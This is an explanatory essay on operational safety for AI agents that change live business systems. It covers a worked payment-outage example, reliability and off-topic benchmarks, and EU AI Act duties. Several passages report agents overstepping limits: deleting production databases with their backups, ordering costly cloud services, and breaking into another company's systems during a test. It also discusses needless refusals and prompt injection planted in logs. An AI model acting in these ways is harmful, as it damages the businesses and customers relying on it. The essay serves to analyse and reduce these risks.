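# Operational Safety for Autonomous AI Systems in Business, and How It Differs from Product Safety

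## AI agents that change live business systems

Operational safety for autonomous AI systems means keeping the risk of harm from their actions acceptable while they are in service, given their authority and surroundings. Product safety concerns whether what a supplier sells is free from unacceptable risk in its intended and foreseeable use. The difference matters because a sound product can still do a great deal of damage if a business gives it the wrong access. Many businesses are connecting AI software to their live computer systems, where it can restart servers, edit configurations, delete data and move customers' traffic between data centres.

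An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is a program that reads and writes text. The tools are other programs that it can call, such as a search through a server's records or a command that restarts the server. To use them, the agent needs credentials, which are digital keys that each tool checks to confirm that a request is permitted. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes an action, a tool executes it, and the result returns to the model as more text. The model then writes the next action, and the loop continues until the task is complete or something stops it.

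A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a chatbot as a system that turns a question into an answer in one pass, with no outside loop and no correction from feedback. In an operations team, a chatbot's wrong answer doesn't affect the servers until a person acts on it, whereas an agent's output is itself an action with side effects. The agent's loop can also be fragile. Zhang and colleagues note that a malformed command, a missing observation or an unrepaired early error can derail everything after it. Evaluators therefore judge chatbots by the quality of their answers and agents by the state in which they leave the system.

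Engineers automated operations long before language models existed, by writing scripts. A script is a fixed list of instructions, for example to delete temporary files older than a week whenever a disk is nine-tenths full. An engineer can read every branch of a script before it runs, but the script can't handle situations its author did not foresee. In TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*, Jim Frey, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that the rules in older automation platforms were fairly static and people had to change them by hand, whereas an agent can gather data and reach its own conclusions about what to do next. Because of this flexibility, nobody can review everything an agent might do before it runs. Many companies compromise by having the agent choose an action and a script carry it out.

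### Production and the people who look after it

Production means the live systems and data on which a business and its customers depend. A test environment is a copy, often filled with made-up data, where a mistake wastes only the team's time. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, Google engineers who keep the company's services running, stresses that a development sandbox contains a failure, while a faulty action in production can disrupt service immediately and widely. It adds that an agent's speed lets a failure spread further and faster than a human operator's error would. Test environments also have less traffic and simpler data than production, so good behaviour in testing is only partial evidence of good behaviour in production.

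Often only its access rights keep an agent out of production. Its credentials may let it only read data or also make changes, and an agent that borrows its developer's credentials can do whatever the developer can. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that at Google's scale, one errant prompt to such an agent could bring down serving infrastructure around the world. They want each agent to have its own identity and only the access its current task needs, a principle security engineers call least privilege.

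Changes to production are mainly releases and configuration changes. A release puts a new version of a program on the servers. A configuration change alters only the program's settings, such as the address of a database or the number of seconds to wait for a reply. Configuration changes can cause incidents even when they look minor. In *Adventures in SRE-land*, an account of his first incident on duty at Google, Newson (2017) wrote that most production problems result from changing something, and that configuration changes caused a significant fraction of the company's incidents. He advised introducing changes gradually, starting with a few servers, and having a tested rollback ready.

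A rollback returns a system to an earlier working state. It works well for programs and settings because the old version still exists and can be reinstalled or reapplied. But if a faulty release has deleted customers' orders, restoring the old program does not bring them back. The business must recover them from a backup, a separate copy made earlier, and anything recorded after the last backup is lost. The backup must also be stored where whatever deleted the data cannot reach it. TechTarget mentions a recent case in which agents deleted production databases together with their backups.

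Monitoring software tracks measurements from production and raises an alert when one leaves its normal range. Urgent alerts go to the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. If the problem is real, the engineer handles it as an incident, meaning an event in production that harms service, data, money or people and calls for a response. Google's engineers first try to stop the damage, then look for the underlying cause, and then write a review called a postmortem. Google estimates that an average incident takes six hours of work in total.

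### Service level objectives and error budgets

No service runs without interruption, and engineers do not aim for one that does. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, one further improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the last, while customers on ordinary phones and networks cannot notice the gain. A team therefore sets a service level objective, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a target value or range for a measured quality of the service. A common choice is availability, the share of time that the service works or the share of requests that succeed.

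The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective leaves over. For 99.9% availability over 30 days the calculation runs:

30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

43,200 minutes × 0.1% = 43.2 minutes

The service may be completely down for 43.2 minutes in those 30 days and still meet its objective, the same figure that Google's *Availability Table* gives for a month. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, compare this allowance to a household budget, which a family is free to spend. Teams may use the allowance to release new versions as long as some of it remains. When it runs out, they halt releases and work on making the service more robust. A network failure that nobody caused uses up the same budget as a bad release, and so would an agent's mistake.

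Tight availability objectives help explain why companies want agents. A 99.99% objective allows only 4.32 minutes of downtime in 30 days, less than the five minutes an on-call engineer at Google typically has to respond. But agents can save some time without the power to change anything. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that giving engineers a machine-written hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigate it by 10%, while people still did all the repairs.

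An error budget measures only what the team has chosen to count. Google chose unplanned downtime because injury to users, lost trust and damage to reputation are much harder to put into one number. It gives the example of a contacts application that may fail to show some profile pictures or may show one user's private contacts to another. Both faults could produce the same number of errors, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down for the leak, deliberately using error budget.

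### A slow payment service

In this invented case, an online retailer runs a payment service that takes a customer's card details, requests authorisation from the bank for the charge and records the order in a database. Its objective is 99.9%. The retailer has given an agent credentials to read logs (running records of what programs do), restart servers and roll back releases. The agent must ask the on-call engineer before it changes anything.

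At 14:00 an alert fires. Payments that normally take one second are taking ten, and one in ten fails because the connection times out. The alert starts the agent. This is the first point where harm can occur, because monitoring can be wrong and repairing a healthy service can only make it worse.

At 14:01 the agent searches the logs. Reading them is mostly harmless, but payment logs may contain names or card numbers, and whatever the agent reads goes to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. A broad search can also put extra load on a database that is already performing poorly. Logs also contain text that strangers have typed, for instance into an address field, and an attacker can plant an instruction there that the model then follows. Papapanagiotou and colleagues include this technique, prompt injection, among the dangers that AI brings to production.

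By 14:04 the agent has found that a new release of the payment service went out at 13:40, and it names that release as the probable cause. Given what Newson says about changes, the agent is probably right, but it could be wrong. The bank's computers may have slowed down at 13:50, in which case undoing the release won't fix the problem and customers will wait longer. People make the same mistake. *Being On-Call* warns that an engineer who has seen the last three alerts come from one cause is strongly tempted to assume that the fourth does too.

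At 14:06 the agent proposes a rollback to the previous release. The engineer will use the proposal to decide whether to roll back, but it may omit the most important fact. For example, if the 13:40 release also corrected an error in the refund calculation, the rollback will bring that error back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI-written code speeds up releases, because dozens of changes, including security patches, may then separate the faulty version from the last good one. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, also point out that a generally safe rollback may be unsafe while the service is receiving a configuration change.

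The engineer approves, and at 14:08 the agent carries out the rollback. This step has the largest blast radius of any here, meaning the most damage a single wrong action can do. The agent may roll back the wrong service, or replace the program on every server at once instead of starting with one. The older version may be unable to read records that the newer one has written since 13:40, in which case payments stop altogether. With steady traffic, a fault that hits one payment in ten would exhaust the month's budget for failed payments in 432 minutes. A total stop would exhaust it in 43 minutes, about ten times as fast. Some payments in progress during the switch may also go through twice, and a second rollback will not reverse the extra charges.

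At 14:12 the agent checks the result. AI Operator, an agent that Google uses as first responder to alerts, waits for a set period after acting, then stops if the alert has cleared and investigates again if it has not. This check is reliable only if it measures the right thing. A service that instantly rejects every payment has excellent response times, so an agent that measured only speed could close an incident it had just made worse. If response times have not improved, the agent may try a restart and then add other remedies, until nobody can tell which change had which effect.

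In this example, the rollback works, and by 14:16 payments take one second again. Since the alert, the fault has used about 1.6 of the 43.2 minutes. The agent writes an account of its actions for the engineer and stops. Writing this account is the last step at which the agent can cause harm. If the account leaves out the refund error, the retailer will keep paying incorrect refunds until somebody notices.

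Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a similar sequence in a simulated outage. Their agent recommended a restart and the engineer agreed, but the restart failed. The agent then found that neighbouring programs were healthy, which pointed to the service's own code or settings, and in under two minutes it traced the fault to a recent configuration change. Google makes the model and staged the outage, so the case illustrates the steps but does not show how often they succeed.

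Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazards and risk. Harm is damage to people, data, money or service, such as the double charge. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as credentials that let the agent replace the program on every server at once. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the retailer can lower the risk by making double charges rarer, smaller or quicker to refund.

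### How common such agents are

Businesses appear to adopt AI agents first in IT operations. TechTarget reports that in a May 2026 Omdia survey of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America, 81% were using, piloting or planning to use agents in IT operations. Data analytics and business intelligence came next at 62%. These figures may come from Omdia's *AI Agents and Identity Security* (2026), which draws on a survey of the same number of people in the same professions and region.

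The 81% combines companies that use agents, companies that are piloting them and companies that only plan to. Agents in use may be changing production systems today, but a pilot may run on test copies or with read-only credentials, and a plan creates no risk yet. TechTarget gives no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit on actual use, and the real share could be far lower. IDC (2026), another research firm, also found that IT operations led other functions in deploying agents, at 60% against 41% for customer service, in a December 2025 survey of 992 respondents. The same presentation reports that 47% of enterprises are still evaluating or piloting agents.

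Neither survey figure separates agents that can change production systems from agents that only read logs and write summaries. Companies seem to consider that difference large. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026), 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval.

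## What operational safety means, and how it differs from reliability and security

A company may hesitate to let an agent act alone because it doubts that its own staff, procedures and access controls are ready, even if it has no complaint about the agent. Industries with dangerous equipment have had the same worry for decades, and the nuclear industry calls the subject operational safety.

### Designing a plant and running it

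The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes its safety requirements for nuclear power plants in separate volumes, one on design and another on commissioning and operation. Its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* is a draft revision of the second volume. Under the draft, the organisation that runs a plant (the operator) has prime responsibility for safety throughout the plant's operation, including for supervising the designers, suppliers and contractors who support the operator. The operator must keep the plant within set limits and conditions, staff every shift with enough authorised people, and put safety ahead of production. A regulator independent of the operator must oversee the plant's operational safety.

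The IAEA describes conservative design, careful manufacture and sound construction as prerequisites for safe operation, but a careless operator can still run a well-built plant badly. Since 1982 the agency has offered reviews by Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs). According to its *OSART Guidelines* (2022), these teams consist of experts who have worked in operating or technical support organisations. They read a plant's documents, interview its staff and watch them work, covering areas that include training, maintenance, emergency preparedness and learning from past events. They then check what people do against the safety standards, so two plants with identical designs could get very different results.

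In aviation and in process industries such as chemicals, safety also depends on both the equipment and how it is used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), a Princeton University study that draws on practice in these industries, reports that aircraft certification aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. That target applies to the aircraft. The airline decides who flies it, how to load it and whether to take off in bad weather, and bad decisions can crash a certified aircraft. Chemical plants use hazard and operability studies, in which engineers work out how a departure from normal running, such as excess pressure in a vessel, could spread and cause an accident.

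An AI agent fits this division less well than a reactor does. The IAEA draft requires the operator to keep access to knowledge of the plant's design throughout the plant's life. By contrast, Habli (2025) observes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that a business deploying a general-purpose AI model often can't see enough of the model or its training data to judge how likely the model is to cause harm. The business therefore has to rely on what it controls, mainly the agent's access and the systems around the agent.

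### Two conflicting definitions in AI research

AI researchers have borrowed the term "operational safety" without agreeing on what it means. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses it for unintended harm that arises during benign, goal-directed use, meaning that the user wanted something legitimate and nobody was attacking the system. The study examines coding agents and draws on 547 failures from public issue reports. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the prices. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost roughly $30.

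*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) defines operational safety as a language model's ability to accept or refuse users' queries appropriately when it has a specific purpose. A bank's assistant, for example, should answer questions about accounts and decline to help with chemistry homework. The paper focuses on the business that deploys the assistant, because an answer outside the assistant's purpose can create a liability even if its content is harmless.

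To measure this ability, Lei and colleagues turned each model into 21 assistants, with names such as bankhelper and medischeduler. They gave each assistant a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, which listed what it should handle and what it must refuse. Each assistant then received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Another model rewrote every off-topic question to look relevant to the assistant's job without changing the answer, so a physics problem might appear as a query about scheduling patients. Across versions in English, Chinese and Hindi, each model received more than 220,000 queries.

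The score combines two rates. A is the share of proper questions the model accepts. R is the share of off-topic questions it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions.

operational safety = (2 × A × R) / (A + R)

This formula is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both rates are high, so a model can't score well by answering everything or by refusing everything. Alibaba's Qwen-3 (235B) accepted 99.05% of proper questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the disguised ones, which makes R 64.01% and the score 77.77%. The English results for this and six other models, in per cent, were:

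| Model | Developer | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24B) | Mistral AI | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | Alibaba | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
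| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | Meta | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are highly unsafe operationally, which is hard to reconcile with two of them scoring above 97%. However, they note that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for operational safety, and they found another disguise that got past leading models. The scores describe models available in 2025 and are a poor guide to newer ones.

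Another of their experiments is relevant to agents that work through long tasks. Acting as a human resources assistant, Meta's Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 68.92% of disguised questions in a new conversation, but only 2.79% when it had just answered one such question.

The two definitions lead to opposite results in simple cases. A bank's assistant that solves a physics problem fails OffTopicEval but causes no harm under Al Hasan and Biswas's definition. An agent that declines physics problems and then deletes the bank's customer database passes OffTopicEval but clearly fails under their definition. The definitions also differ on whether attacks count. About 94% of OffTopicEval's queries are disguised questions, which are attacks on the assistant, so a definition limited to benign use would exclude most of the benchmark.

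OffTopicEval doesn't test actions. Lei and colleagues call their assistants agents, but the assistants only reply to questions, which makes them closer to chatbots. Lei and colleagues defend the test as a proxy, arguing that a model that answers a plainly forbidden question is no longer under control and may ignore more important rules too. That is plausible, but a benchmark that scores only replies can't show whether models that answer off-topic questions are also more likely to issue destructive commands. The retailer's payment agent could refuse every request for a recipe and still make a mistake within its assigned work, such as rolling back the wrong service.

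Al Hasan and Biswas do cover actions, but their definition has no threshold. They count brittle or low-quality fixes as harm, alongside damage to infrastructure, so almost any agent will sometimes be operationally unsafe. A business therefore can't tell from the definition whether an agent is safe enough to run. The definition also omits the agent's access, although the $2,400 bill was possible only because the agent could order paid services.

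### A working definition

Habli defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition allows for acceptable risk because complex technologies are rarely absolutely safe. By extension, a working definition of operational safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by an agent's actions in service, given its authority and surroundings.

An agent is in service when its actions can affect live systems. The retailer's agent was in service as soon as it had working credentials for the payment service, even on nights when no alert fired. The same software running on a test copy of those systems isn't in service, and its mistakes there are useful information about its quality.

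An agent's authority includes both what it is able to do and what its instructions allow, and the two often differ. The retailer told its agent to ask before changing anything. If the agent's credentials allowed it to roll back a release without asking, only its compliance with that instruction could keep a wrong diagnosis from causing a wrong rollback. A risk assessment therefore has to start from what the credentials permit.

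Habli argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so an AI system's surroundings matter. He includes the other software, hardware and people around it, as well as organisational pressures such as relying on technology to make up for a staff shortage. For example, restarting a server at four in the morning is harmless if a spare can take over, but restarting it during a sale with no spare is expensive. The same agent can therefore be safe in one company and unsafe in another.

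Calculation only partly settles whether a risk is acceptable. Habli also asks to whom it is acceptable and what the alternatives are. The retailer may accept one double charge in every 100,000 payments because refunds are cheap, but a customer whose rent payment bounces as a result had no say in that decision. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part in such decisions. The alternatives matter because an error rate that looks alarming by itself may still be an improvement if the work would otherwise fall to a tired engineer at three in the morning.

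Nobody can be certain that the risk is acceptable, so Habli recommends stating how confident one is and why. Safety engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument that lays out the evidence and assumptions for others to challenge. For the retailer, one assumption would be that the previous release can read every record the new one has written.

### Whether lost money and data count as harm

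Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical damage. Habli puts human physical health first and property after it, with psychological health and the environment as more recent additions. On this narrow view, an agent that wipes a retailer's order history has caused a serious business loss, but it is doubtful whether that counts as a safety incident. A good reason to define safety narrowly is that a safety team that must also prevent overspending has less time for faults that could kill someone.

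Habli also describes an expansive view of safety that includes discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. He leaves open whether these harms belong to safety or to the broader field of responsible AI, but asks for systematic attention to them either way. Researchers who study agents already count financial losses as safety issues. Al Hasan and Biswas treat the cloud bill as a safety failure, and Rabanser and colleagues treat wrong refund amounts and leaks of personal data as safety violations.

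The wider view is more useful for agents in business operations, at least where it covers money, data and service. Few of these agents control anything that can injure a person directly, so the narrow view would leave little to assess. The same action can also cause either kind of harm. Deleting a database table costs a retailer money, but it endangers patients if the table held a hospital's records of drug allergies. The drawback of the wider view is that "unsafe" may come to mean only "expensive". A business can limit this problem if it grades harms by severity and decides in advance which small losses to accept, as it already does for downtime with an error budget.

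### Reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that agents don't yet fit this definition, partly because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. Agents also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to calculate a probability.

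They therefore use twelve metrics to measure four properties of an agent's behaviour. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with disturbances such as a reworded instruction or a tool that times out. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are.

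Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. They had the agents attempt each task five times, and also tested them with reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tools that had a one-in-five chance of failing.

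To measure outcome consistency, the researchers take the share p of each task's five runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure concerns only whether the agent's runs end the same way. The formula corrects an earlier version in the study's preprint, which gave zero to any task with mixed results and made agents look less consistent than they were.

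Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but often in a different order. Smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instruction.

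The result on predictability probably matters most for on-call work. Recent models estimate their overall success rate more accurately than older ones did, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at predicting which tasks they will fail. A business therefore can't count on such an agent to call an engineer when it should.

Rabanser and colleagues grant that perfectly accurate models would make the problem disappear, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. A more serious limit on their evidence is that neither benchmark involves running servers. They also used only one software set-up per benchmark and had another AI model judge the safety violations.

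They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. This score can still hide a disaster, because an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of its tasks scores 0.975, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of its tasks. A retailer might tolerate the first agent but should not let the second handle payments.

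Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference between reliability and safety with two imaginary file-management agents, each of which completes 80% of its tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes seconds to fix. The other has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers needed hours to reconstruct. A single model can also score higher on safety where it scores lower on reliability. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.79 and a safety score of 1.00 on one benchmark, and 0.89 and 0.96 on the other, although the two benchmarks check different rules.

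The retailer's agent could be reliable but unsafe. Suppose it responds to every slow-payment alert with a restart, which clears the alert within two minutes every time but also charges a few customers twice. Another agent could be reasonably safe but unreliable, and so of limited use. Suppose it finds the cause of slow payments only half the time and gives different answers to the same evidence on different nights, but it can only read a cleaned copy of the logs, and an engineer checks whatever it suggests.

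An unreliable system becomes a safety problem when people rely on it to prevent harm. The second agent is therefore safe only while nobody depends on it to detect payment failures. If the retailer dismissed its on-call engineers and relied on the agent alone, half of those failures would continue until customers complained.

### Security

Security deals with harm that an adversary intends. Habli separates safety from security by intent, calling unintended harm a safety accident or incident and malicious harm a security event. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise distinguish their subject from research on attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversaries from their measurements. In Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information, the same group warns that agents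 fail even without adversaries, so a business that kept out every attacker would still have an operational safety problem.

The line between operational safety and security is harder to draw in practice. Al Hasan and Biswas study benign use, but they introduce their study with a compromised release of Amazon's coding assistant, which normally means an attacker tampered with it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because a caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the passenger, so there is no adversary and no harm. But anyone who guesses a booking reference could skip the check the same way, and an attacker may discover this before the airline does.

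If a stranger types an instruction into an address field and a retailer's agent obeys it and deletes orders, this prompt injection is a security event by Habli's test, because the stranger intended the harm even though the retailer did not. But the size of the loss depends on what the agent's credentials allow, as it would if the agent had deleted the orders by mistake. Least privilege therefore helps against both attacks and mistakes, and a business can apply it without first deciding which is more likely.

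Some controls improve safety but weaken security, or the reverse. A credential that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief, but it may expire while the agent is halfway through moving customers' traffic between data centres. For the equivalent problem in nuclear plants, the IAEA draft requires operators to consider security objectives within their safety programmes. A business could similarly have the people who set credential limits agree on them with the people who repair outages.

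### Difficult cases

Habli's account of causation includes cases in which a person acts on an agent's bad advice, because it counts indirect effects, such as those of a system that advises a doctor who makes the final decision. A strict reading of "an agent's actions" would exclude these cases, since the agent changed nothing itself. Rabanser and colleagues describe a real example, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, so he bought a full-fare ticket. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

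It is reasonable to count advice as an action when the business expects someone to follow it and gives that person little chance to check it. An on-call engineer with five minutes to respond is in that position, but a team that reviews a proposal over several days usually isn't. Excluding all advice would let a business call any agent safe by having an engineer paste its commands into a terminal, while including all advice would make every misleading manual a safety incident.

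A needless refusal during an outage is also hard to classify. Stopping often prevents further damage, and refusing looks cautious. But if payments have stopped completely and the agent declines a harmless restart, the five minutes before an engineer responds use up nearly 12% of the retailer's monthly downtime allowance. "Actions" therefore has to include refusing and stopping. Whether a refusal is unsafe depends on the circumstances, above all on whether anyone else is ready to act.

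OffTopicEval penalises needless refusals, but not heavily enough for this purpose. Of the twelve open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in the main comparison by Lei and colleagues, Mistral (24B) had the best English score even though it refused about 27% of proper questions. A remedy for one kind of error can also cause the other. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, the score of Llama-3.3 (70B) rose from 53.92% to 94.99%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of proper questions, up from 3%.

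It is safer to judge whether an agent is "in service" by what it can reach than by whether its owner calls the exercise a test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A tester may not consider an agent under test to be in service, but the systems it reaches may be another company's production systems. An agent in a test environment with a route to the internet may therefore count as in service.

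The same event can be both a security incident and a safety incident. If an AI agent being tested enters an outside company's systems, that company has to respond as it would to any break-in. For the tester, it is a safety incident if no person intended the intrusion. Habli asks who must find the risk acceptable, and here it is the outside company, because it never agreed to take part in the test.

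## How operational safety differs from product safety

When an agent does damage in production, both its supplier and the business that ran it may have made mistakes. Product safety concerns whether the supplier's model, tool or cloud service was acceptably safe for its intended and foreseeable use. The retailer's payment agent could have met that standard on the day of purchase and become dangerous a week later, when an engineer gave it credentials for the customer database.

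### The main ideas of product safety

Product safety law sets requirements that suppliers must meet before they sell a product, while product liability law determines who pays if the product causes harm. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety requirements for AI systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules on compensation for defective products and counts software as a product.

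A safety assessment begins with the product's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, this is the use, and the conditions of use, that the supplier describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a supplier sells an agent for reading logs and drafting incident reports, restarting servers is outside the agent's intended purpose.

The supplier also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. A supplier can easily foresee that a developer in a hurry may lend an agent his own administrator credentials, but it can hardly foresee that one customer's old invoicing program crashes whenever a particular server restarts.

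Placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time. That is the moment at which the product is legally judged. Before then, some products must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the legal requirements. Depending on the product, either an independent body or the manufacturer alone carries out the assessment.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the other products likely to be connected to it. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so an agent isn't defective just because a competitor's agent makes fewer errors. An agent would probably be defective if its approval feature sometimes let a command through before the engineer had answered.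 It is much less clear that an agent is defective if it deletes a table that its owner's instructions allowed it to delete.

| | Product safety | Operational safety |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | The model, tool or service as supplied, with its instructions | One agent at work, with its credentials, data and supervision |
| Time of judgement | Before first supply, and again when the supplier changes the product | Before the agent receives credentials, and for as long as it holds them |
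| Duty-holder | Mainly the supplier | Mainly the deployer |
| Evidence | Supplier's tests, technical documentation, conformity assessment, reports from customers | Trials on the deployer's own systems, reviews of access rights, logs, postmortems |
| Kinds of harm | In EU law, mainly harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, and individuals' property and private data | The same harms, and also lost service, money and business data |

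Even if a supplier has tested its agent on a thousand simulated outages, only the retailer can find out whether a rollback is safe with its own releases and database. But the retailer sees only its own incidents, so it may never notice a fault that occurs once in 50,000 restarts. The supplier of a widely used agent could find that fault by comparing reports from many customers.

### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

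Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes providers as the developers of AI systems and deployers as the users. Under the Act's more exact definitions, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Article 2, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers based outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market.

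A retailer that buys a finished agent is a deployer. If it builds an agent from a purchased model and its own scripts, it may also be a provider, because the Act counts a developer's own first use of a system as putting it into service. Under the Directive, a company that develops a product for its own use is similarly a manufacturer.

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category that covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. Deployers of other systems have light obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The retailer should therefore help its on-call engineers understand the payment agent, although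 this duty doesn't specify which credentials the agent should have.

Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems have duties like those of a plant operator. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act is therefore a product safety law that also regulates operation, at least for high-risk systems.

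A provider's duties also continue after the sale. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information about the system's performance throughout its life, including information from deployers. The Act originally let the European Commission impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The European Union amended the Act to remove that power so that providers would have more flexibility, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

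A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A deployer also becomes a provider if it gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by connecting a general office assistant to the safety controls of a power station.

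Under the amended Act, the original supplier is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A business that ignores such a notice may have all the duties of a provider without much of the information it needs to fulfil them.

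Issuing wider credentials is probably not a substantial modification. Under the Directive's definition, the change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type, must not have been foreseen in the manufacturer's risk assessment, and must create a new hazard or increase the risk. Neither law's definition mentions access rights, and credentials look more like part of the product's use than part of the product. Adding a deletion tool to an agent that could previously only read logs is more likely to qualify, because it changes what the agent can do.

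The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Union postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers update agent software often, so its exemption may be short, although not every update changes the design significantly.

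An agent's supplier and deployer may also answer to different regulators. If a company builds an agent on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company's compliance, while a national authority still supervises a retailer that uses the agent.

### When an infrastructure agent counts as high-risk

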